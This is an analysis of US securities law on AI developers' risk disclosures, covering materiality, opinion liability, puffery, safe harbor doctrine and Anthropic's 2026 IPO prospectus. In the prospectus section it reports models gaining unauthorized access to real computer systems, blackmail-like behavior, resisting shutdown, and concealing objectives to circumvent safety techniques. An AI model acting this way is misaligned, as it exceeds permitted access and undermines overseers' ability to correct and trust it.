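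Public debate can make a forecast less material, but only if the debate covers what the company knows. In *In re Apple Computer Securities Litigation* (1989), the Ninth Circuit rejected most of the claims about Apple's optimistic statements on its Lisa computer because the press had widely reported the risks. It allowed claims about a new disk drive to continue because Apple's internal tests had found problems with the drive that the press had not reported.

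Investors in AI companies have heard many times that AI could be catastrophic, and they can read Hubinger's estimate that the chance is more than 10%. A developer could reasonably argue that another general warning would add nothing to what they know, but it couldn't argue this about an unpublished finding that its next model had evaded its safeguards in testing.

### Can extinction be material?

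Human extinction seems to be the most material risk, since shareholders would lose everything and, under *Basic*, a threat to a company's existence can be material even at a low probability. Ervine (2026), in a securities law blog post titled *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, calls it "the worst risk," but also asks "who could sue in an AI extinction scenario?" She notes that AI companies' chief executives have speculated about extinction publicly, so a prospectus saying AI could transform the world for the better would seem strange without a warning that AI could also end it.

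Materiality depends on what an investor would want to know when deciding whether to buy, so a forecast of catastrophe can be material even if no investor would survive the catastrophe to sue. If a hidden forecast leaks and the shares fall, investors can sue over that loss long before anyone finds out whether the forecast was right.

A better objection is that extinction would destroy every investment equally. Someone who sells a developer's shares and buys government bonds is no safer, so the risk gives her little reason to prefer either. Securities law exists to help people choose between investments, and on this view a forecast of extinction doesn't by itself help them choose.

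In practice, if a board believed the forecast, it might shelve a profitable model. If the public learned of the forecast, regulators might restrict the company and its staff might leave. All of these would affect the share price while there was still a market. Companies already describe the risk in this indirect way. When Ervine searched SEC filings, she found companies warning that AI might have broad effects on society and connecting those effects to reputational harm. Anthropic's later filing described the risk more explicitly.

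A forecast of extinction can therefore be material, but mostly because of its side effects. Investors' losses are a very small part of what is at stake. A 0.1% chance of extinction means about eight million expected deaths, along with an expected loss of $1 billion for the hypothetical developer's shareholders, which is a twelfth of their expected loss from the 2% incident.

### Harm to outsiders

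Under securities law, harm to outsiders is material only to the extent that it affects the investment, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new regulation. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, because limited liability protects their other assets. If the invented developer caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth. The remaining $9 trillion would fall on other people and would not make the forecast any more material.

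Companies now warn investors about AI much more often. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

British reports show the same pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. That year, only 4.3% of reports contained risk disclosure that the study rated as substantive, meaning that it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. That standard is demanding, and the study's finer classifications were noisier than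 its count of mentions. Still, only seven reports in the collection disclosed a harm that AI had already caused.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. It used 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of each. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

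In half of these cases (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. In 845 cases it had disclosed the risk both before and after. The company first disclosed the risk afterwards in only 99 cases. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk in the first incident but not in the second. The gap in disclosure rates is too large to be due to chance. When Allmendinger and colleagues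 randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29% of the social harms, compared with 1% in the actual data.

The headline figure of one half covers about a decade, but the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though disclosures still almost never covered harms to society. The matching was also generous, since a vague sentence about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. The sample left out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

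A missing disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke the law. A single misleading image in Google's search results, for example, is too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost, so they couldn't tell whether companies hid material risks or correctly judged that the harm would never affect their shareholders. They think the second explanation fits social harms better, because these harms rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

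They suggest that public authorities make such harms expensive for companies. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, which is large enough to matter to investors. They also suggest "double materiality", under which companies must report serious effects on other people even if those effects never cost the company anything. European sustainability reporting standards already do this, but none of their ten topics specifically addresses AI.

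## When does an internal forecast make a public statement misleading?

Investors can challenge a developer's statement that "we believe the risk from our models is low" if the company's own forecasts point the other way, even though the statement is an opinion and contains no number. The Supreme Court set out the grounds for such a challenge in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

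Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued under Section 11, alleging that the opinion was wrong. An appeals court found that allegation sufficient, but the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion is not false merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that it might not be, so the statement is true even if the coffee is cold. Likewise, a later disaster does not make the statement "we believe the risk is low" false.

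An opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect it to include.

### Testing the word "low"

Anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it. If an executive tells investors that the risk is low, and the same week tells a colleague that she thinks it is high, she has misstated a fact about her own beliefs. The Court made an exception for a speaker who thinks she is lying but happens to be right. That exception is hard to apply to a probability, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a low risk and a 20% risk.

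A sincere opinion can still include a false statement of fact. A company that says "We believe the risk is low because our filters screen every conversation" is also making a factual claim about its filters. If they were switched off on some platforms, as Anthropic's were on its contractor platforms, the statement would be false even if the company honestly believed it.

Internal forecasts matter most when a company states an opinion without giving its basis. The Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. Investors would expect the company to have consulted a lawyer, and the statement could mislead them if it had not, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. The law firm Seyfarth explains that investors would similarly expect medical professionals to have vetted an opinion about whether a drug works. If an AI developer says it considers its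 models low-risk, investors would presumably expect qualified people to have tested them and the opinion to fit the results reasonably well.

A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court said an opinion is not misleading merely because the company knows "some fact cutting the other way." According to White & Case, another law firm, the Court also required judges to take account of hedges and disclaimers, and said that identifying the right omitted facts is "no small task for an investor." In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit rejected a claim against Sanofi, which had been publicly optimistic that its drug would be approved while the Food and Drug Administration was privately criticizing the design of its trials. Investors knew that regulators and drug companies argue about trial design, and Sanofi had not claimed that the regulator was satisfied.

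Anthropic's August rating of "low" would be hard to attack on these grounds, because the company disclosed that its senior staff disagreed about it. Its statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" is easier to attack. Because the statement lacks "we believe", a reader could take it for a measurement and would have no hint of the doubts in the private version.

*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, and *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (Bloomberg Law) questions how well the *Omnicare* standard fits Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter. The Second and Ninth Circuits still use that standard to decide whether an opinion is misleading under Rule 10b-5, and they consider scienter separately.

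### Puffery

Courts dismiss claims based on puffery, which is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably puffery, even if the company's safety team is very pessimistic about the risks.

In *Dolly v. GitLab* (2025), investors alleged that GitLab, a software company, had exaggerated what its AI tools could do. According to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026), the court dismissed the complaint partly because GitLab had used phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel", which signaled optimism rather than verifiable fact. The investors cited statements from three former employees, but none identified a feature that had underperformed.

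Technical language is riskier than plain language. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy." In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed claims that "fully driverless" was misleading, because investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. The court allowed the claims about "Level 4 autonomy" because an engineering society defines Level 4, and the court could compare the cars with that definition. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, conclude that companies are safer using nontechnical language in public.

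Keeping public statements vague would help developers avoid liability, but it would leave investors knowing less. If a developer says its model is "below our threshold for novel biological weapons," others can check that claim against its published threshold and test results. Calling the same model "responsibly developed" tells investors almost nothing and carries almost no legal risk.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

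The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection for predictions. Its safe harbor blocks private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement that proves wrong if the company labeled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could cause a different result. It also blocks them if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Because either condition is enough, many courts hold that good warnings protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe.

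But the warnings must be honest. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *In re Harman* (2015) that a warning does not protect a company if it implies that no problem is in sight when the company can already see serious danger ahead.

The safe harbor doesn't bind the SEC, and it covers only companies that already file public reports, so OpenAI cannot use it while private. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a developer that publishes an optimistic forecast gets no statutory protection for it in its first prospectus but may get it in its first annual report. Courts have a similar doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which can protect a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it.

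The SEC does not appear to have changed the exclusion for initial public offerings. Congress wrote it into the statute, but also allowed the SEC to create further exemptions by rule. The SEC's May 2026 proposals would widen other safe harbors, which concern "gun-jumping", or promoting an offering too early, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). Those safe harbors would not shield a false forecast from a fraud claim, and WilmerHale (2026) still described the changes as proposals in July. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested in February protecting companies from lawsuits for failing to report how highly publicized events affect them. That protection might cover a widely reported AI incident, but probably not a forecast the public has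 never seen.

The safe harbor may also not cover forecasts of catastrophe. The statute defines forward-looking statements mainly as financial projections, management's plans (such as "We expect to release our next model in June") and the assumptions behind them. A company that said "Our next model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon" would be making a prediction about the world, and to be protected it would have to argue that the prediction was an assumption behind its plans.

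The safe harbor does not protect false statements about the present or past. "We expect our next model to pass its safety tests" is a forecast, but "testing has gone well" describes what has already happened. If the model failed last week, the second statement is false, and attaching it to a forecast doesn't protect it.

An internal forecast is hard to classify under this distinction because it is about the future, but the company's having made it is a present fact. If a company publicly predicts a smooth release while its own experts put the chance of failure at 50%, investors will argue that it has concealed a present fact. The company will reply that planners always produce competing estimates, and that the safe harbor would protect nothing if each one counted as a present fact. This reply is persuasive if the forecast was one of several, but less so if it was the company's only estimate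 and the public statement contradicted it.

### Warning that something "could" happen after it has

Risk factor disclosures used to be mainly a defense, because a company could show that it had warned investors of what later went wrong. Investors now also use them as evidence of fraud when a company warned that something "could" happen after it had already happened.

Alphabet's annual report for 2017 warned that privacy concerns could damage its reputation. An internal review then found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers. Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investors had plausibly alleged that these reports were misleading, because Alphabet knew the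 risk had materialized. According to Cooley PubCo (2021), the court described how legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would bring immediate scrutiny from regulators, and how the company then chose to conceal the discovery. This is unusually strong evidence of scienter because it suggests a motive as well as knowledge.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), holding that Facebook's warning about data misuse could be misleading even though the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it issued the warning. By early 2016, Facebook had determined that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. The creator of a personality quiz taken by about 270,000 people had used it to collect data on tens of millions of their friends. Facebook's annual report in February 2017 still warned only that misuse of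 data "could" harm its business. When newspapers revealed the scale of the misuse in March 2018, its shares fell nearly 18% within a week. One judge dissented from this holding because investors had not alleged that Facebook knew the misuse would immediately harm it.

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* sided with the investors, comparing Facebook to a realtor who says that a rise in crime could reduce a house's value without mentioning a recent wave of burglaries. It conceded that context matters, since someone who says that rain would cancel next month's concert has not implied that it was dry yesterday. After hearing argument, the justices dismissed *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) without deciding it.

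The appeals courts still disagree about when a risk warning is misleading. The Sixth Circuit has treated risk factors as statements about the future that tell investors little about the present. After eight batches of its chicken in China tested positive for drug residues, KFC's owner warned of possible food safety problems, and the court rejected a claim against the company in an unpublished 2015 decision. The Second Circuit takes a middle position. Mondaq reports that it allowed claims against the exercise-bike maker Peloton over a warning in its August and November 2021 filings, when the consequences it described had already occurred, but not over the same warning in May. In May 2026 it ruled for the clothing retailer Gap, holding that repeating a generic warning is not fraud unless the company told investors that the risk was merely hypothetical, according to the National Law Review's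 *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company's Risk Disclosures* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has kept its stricter rule. Funko, a toy company, warned that it might have trouble managing its inventory. Investors alleged that it already did, and the court allowed that claim in February 2026. Davis Polk notes that the court applied the safe harbor to some of Funko's predictions about its future distribution, but not to the inventory warnings. In September the court declined to rehear the case and added to its opinion, *Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc* (2026), that the harms "had already happened and were ongoing."

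Between those two dates, a different panel limited the rule in *Steamfitters Local 449 Pension & Retirement Security Funds v. SunPower Corporation* (2026). SunPower had warned investors that parts of its solar systems might fail. A manufacturing error had already left some of them prone to cracking, but the investors could not plausibly allege that anyone at SunPower knew. The panel held that a risk "materializes" only when the company knows of the defect. Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026) points out that investors cannot avoid this requirement by describing their claim as one about an omission. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later panels, but the panel relied on earlier decisions that do.

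A developer would probably win under *SunPower* if it warned that its safeguards "could" fail without anyone there knowing that its filters were already off. If it repeated the warning after finding out, it would be in much the same position as Alphabet.

### When is a risk too likely for "could"?

A forecast differs from the events in these cases because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose Corvane warns investors that its safeguards "could" be late. The warning seems fair if its safety team privately puts the chance at 30%. If the team puts it at 95%, most readers would feel misled, though "could" is still literally true.

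No court appears to have set a percentage at which an internal forecast makes a public statement misleading. In the Facebook appeal, the two sides agreed that a risk factor can mislead by misstating how large a risk is. But "could" gives little indication of size, so its meaning depends on the surrounding text. Corvane would be in more legal danger if it listed the delay among dozens of remote hazards, or called it "unlikely" elsewhere, than if it put the delay first and explained that it had missed similar deadlines before.

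Some courts have said that a warning is misleading only if the company knows of an event that is virtually certain to cause the harm. The Justice Department argued against this test because investors care about harms that are far from certain. The department is right that such harms can be material, but a forecast can matter to investors without making the word "could" misleading. For example, a 50% chance of losing half of Corvane's revenue is plainly material, but "could" still describes it fairly.

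Investors usually have a stronger case if they can find something that has already gone wrong. In *In re Westinghouse* (1996), the Third Circuit allowed a claim against a company that said its loss reserves might prove inadequate if the economy worsened, when it allegedly knew they already were. If Corvane has already told its cloud provider to expect a late launch, that is better evidence than the 95% forecast behind it.

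Whether a warning is misleading depends largely on what the company warned about. If a developer says that its models "could evade our safeguards" after one has done so in testing, the event it warns of has arguably already occurred. That would not be true of a warning that its models "could cause mass casualties". In the first case, the developer could still argue that tests exist to find failures, and that a failure in a test environment is not the danger it meant. That argument would be stronger for a contrived test than for one meant to reproduce ordinary use.

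### Whose forecast is the company's?

A company's opinion can mislead by omitting information the company has, which may include forecasts that no executive has read. Scienter depends on the state of mind of particular people, so courts have to decide whose counts.

For forecasts within the statute's safe harbor, a company is liable only if an executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew that it was false or misleading. For other statements, many courts consider the state of mind of the people who made or approved them. In *In re ChinaCast* (2015), the Ninth Circuit attributed a chief executive's fraud to his company even though he had been looting it. In a separate case against Omnicare in 2014, the Sixth Circuit also included employees who supplied information for a statement or reviewed it before publication. In that circuit, a company could therefore have scienter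 if a safety lead helped write "the risk is low" while hiding a worse forecast, even if no executive knew.

Three examples show how much this matters. In each, the developer publicly states that it believes the risk from its current models is low.

If a researcher writes on an internal message board that there is a 10% chance that the company's models will contribute to a catastrophe within a year, and most of her colleagues disagree, the company can probably leave her estimate out of its public statements. As Greenberg Traurig recounts, the Supreme Court said that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved the practice. The post is also weak evidence of scienter unless someone responsible for the public statement read it and took it seriously. Her estimate would matter more if she had run the only relevant test, but the important omission would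 then be the test result rather than the estimate.

A new Connecticut law could make it harder for directors to deny seeing such warnings. It requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymized internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use these summaries to argue that a company knew its public statements were false. A summary would prove that the directors received a warning, but not that they believed it.

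**A median sent to the chief executive.** The company asks its 12-person safety team for forecasts, and the median is also 10%. The chief executive receives it a week before she approves the public statement. Calling the risk "low" anyway is much closer to ignoring a lawyer's advice, because the company gave the team the job of answering the question. She may sincerely disagree with the team, but investors would expect "low" to reflect its view or to come with a warning that it disagreed. She would also struggle to persuade a court that investors consider a 10% chance of catastrophe "low."

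The email proves what she knew, which is usually the hardest part of scienter to establish, but it doesn't prove that she meant to deceive anyone. If half the team had answered 1% and the other half 19%, the median would be 10% even though nobody gave that answer, and she would have good reason to distrust it. A note from that week explaining her doubts would help her far more than an explanation her lawyers wrote after the lawsuit began.

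Suppose the safety team writes a formal report concluding that the risk is high, but the board discusses and rejects it, then approves the word "low" for the public statement. The board's view is the company's, so the opinion is sincere if the directors believe it. But they knew about the report, and the case would depend on why they rejected it. If outside experts found an error in its method, the board was weighing competing evidence, as *Omnicare* allows. If the minutes show that directors worried mainly about the effect on a product launch, the case begins to resemble Alphabet's.

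After *Omnicare*, Haynes Boone suggested that companies consider how best to record the resolution of internal disagreements. A board can use such a record in its defense if it had good reasons for its decision, but otherwise the record becomes evidence against it. The company could also tell investors that its safety team had reached a different conclusion, which would remove most of the danger.

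Investors normally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge has found their complaint sufficient. To get that far, the complaint must support a strong inference of scienter, at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors therefore need a leak, a former employee or a regulator's findings. *3 Securities Litigation Trends To Watch In 2026* (Cosenza, Cording and Ekono, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court had agreed to consider, in a case against the chipmaker NVIDIA, how much investors must say about internal documents, but it dismissed that appeal too in late 2024.

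Courts sometimes infer that executives knew about a problem because it affected an important part of the business. JD Supra's *February Securities Litigation Brief* explains that in *Funko*, the Ninth Circuit inferred that senior executives would have known about serious inventory problems because inventory was central to the company. Investors could similarly argue that an AI developer's executives would have known the results of safety tests on its main model. This argument would be stronger for a failed test that delayed a release than for a forecast in one team's files.

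### Most AI cases are about exaggeration

Investors filed 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 over five years and says that a significant majority accused companies of overstating what their AI could do, which lawyers call "AI washing."

In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app called Nate. He allegedly told investors that the app's AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. According to the government, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first of its kind to move toward a trial instead of a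 settlement.

These cases establish that ordinary fraud law applies to statements about AI, but they involve facts that were easy to check, such as whether people in a call center were placing orders. A developer accused of understating danger would be defending a judgment about something that may never happen, which makes both falsity and scienter harder to prove.

A December 2025 ruling for Tesla shows how uncertainty can help a defendant. Investors alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misrepresented the safety of its self-driving technology and when it would be ready. Pao and colleagues report that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the case's dismissal. Musk had said that people drive more safely with the technology's help, not that the technology drives more safely than people. Tesla had also warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which weakened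 any inference that its missed deadlines were fraudulent. A frontier developer could make a similar argument about almost any safety forecast, unless its own staff had given it a much worse forecast that it did not disclose.

The Cruise case comes closest to a ruling on understated danger. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account emerged only after California suspended Cruise's permit. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences enough to allege falsity and scienter. But the case concerned the concealment of an accident that had already happened, and no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company misled investors by concealing its own forecast of one.

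## What did Anthropic tell investors when it went public?

Anthropic had to describe the dangers of its own technology in a prospectus subject to Section 11. It published the registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it at least three times. On November 17 it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, and trading began the next day. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for about $93.5 billion, according to its notice of the closing (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11 applies to the statement as worded on the effective date, not to the October version that most commentators read.

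Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of nonvoting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a private placement. It did not register those shares, so the seven buyers cannot sue over them under Section 11. They would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 or on whatever promises they negotiated.

Ordinary shareholders can do little to change how Anthropic handles risk. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

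### What had already happened

The Alphabet and Facebook cases make it important to separate Anthropic's warnings about the future from its accounts of the past and present. Some of its disclosures concern past events. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other parties' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

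EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new model to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Anthropic also described conditions that already exist. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The models have also become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic therefore relies for some of its safety work on models that are getting harder to check. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026)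 quotes the company calling its safeguards "incomplete" and conceding that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's remaining warnings were about what might happen. It said its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their behavior. It also warned that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models, and that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The insurance warning matters to shareholders because the company would have to bear any loss it could not insure.

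Anthropic told investors in one sentence that people had already circumvented its safeguards and that the safeguards "may fail to operate as intended." It presented such a failure only as a possibility, although its biological weapons filters had been off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. An investor could claim that this resembles Alphabet's warning about privacy problems it already knew it had. The claim would probably fail, because Anthropic had published the lapse in its August risk report and investors could take it into account.

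### A forecast revised before the sale

In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company changed its account of AI's effect on research speed in successive versions of the prospectus.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had already happened. The amendment also included a new forecast that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

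On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold." It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two documents are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes.

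Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. An internal risk forecast changed the company's position on its own safety policy, and the company disclosed the change in a securities filing. Section 11 gave it a strong reason to do so, because if Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold but left "may imminently meet" in the final prospectus, it would have been describing a present fact as a possibility. SEC staff may also have asked for changes. The agency normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its comments, so any comments on this one should appear no earlier than mid-December.

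Anthropic disclosed its conclusion but not the forecast behind it. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts of how future models would perform on certain measures but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. Investors could learn that Anthropic expected at least a doubling, but not whether it expected much more.

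### No probability of catastrophe

None of the detailed accounts of the prospectus mentions a probability or a date for catastrophic harm. The closest thing to a date is the word "imminently", which referred to the speed of research. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and elsewhere that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards.

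Anthropic's executives have been blunter. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Ortutay writes that he warned in September that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take control of the whole internet. Someone who read only the sentence about "concerns" would learn that people inside Anthropic were worried, but not that the chief executive was one of them.

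In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the risks could be overcome if people acted decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good." This is consistent with his estimate, since a 25% chance of disaster leaves a 75% chance of avoiding one. But a company can give very different impressions of the same estimate depending on which of those figures it mentions.

The prospectus describes existing models more harshly than the August risk report did. In the report, Anthropic rated their risks "low" and held that they fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In the prospectus, it told investors that the models had already demonstrated abilities that could meaningfully help an attacker. Both statements can be true under the threshold's revised wording. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports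 that Anthropic responded to Coxon's resignation by pointing to its testing and safety policy. Safeguards can be both the strongest in the industry and "incomplete", but investors learn only from the second description that the safeguards may not work.

Leaving Amodei's estimate out of the prospectus probably did not mislead investors, because he had stated it publicly. Leaving out a much higher estimate that he had shared only with the board would be more likely to mislead them.

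### Was the filing candid?

Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid" and described its risk factors as the wildest in the history of public offerings. The risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that investors would find it unusually hard to weigh the technology's potential benefits against its risks.

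The length of a company's risk factors is a poor measure of its candor, however. Those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, run to 50,400 words, and Anthropic's include ordinary warnings about customers, debt and cloud contracts. Anthropic's descriptions of what particular models did are better evidence of candor, because a company can't copy them from another company's filing.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot." He objected that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The sentence about "concerns" supports him, since Anthropic reported that people had raised them without saying whether it shared them.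 His criticism is weaker for the company's current models, because Anthropic disclosed so much about their misbehavior.

He also noticed that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to rivals if that plan failed. The acceleration forecast therefore matters to investors as both a selling point and a risk, because the faster research the company is offering them could also advance faster than the safeguards.

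Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained instead that Anthropic accounted for how AI might harm its shareholders but not how its products might harm everyone else. He proposed that it publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", partly because Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. In it, Anthropic would have to explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

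Several of his examples, including a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Kenyan content moderator, involve harms that other organizations caused, so it is not obvious that Anthropic should have reported them. His criticism is really of securities law, because Anthropic could fully comply with it and still omit most of what he wants to know.

Few frontier developers have published a comparable filing. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI but also builds rockets. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in its filing of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 in Anthropic's 335-page filing. OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement. Meta's filing is a poor comparison because the company went public in 2012, as a social network.

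### The delay Amodei announced on November 30

Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

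This is probably the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus, but no source confirms it. Both delays concerned pretraining and lasted more than a month, and Anthropic gave the security of model weights as a reason for both. Amodei added a second reason, the quality of the model's alignment. The prospectus delay has no published dates, and Anthropic described it as something it had already done, while the delay in the essay was still under way when the shares went on sale. Amodei's explanation, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, does not mention the prospectus.

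If there was only one delay, Anthropic told buyers the most important fact before they paid. If there was a second, Anthropic may have left it out of the prospectus, because pretraining that should have started in November was probably already late, or about to be, on November 18.

Either way, the delay could matter to investors, because a company can lose customers through a delay that does very little for safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

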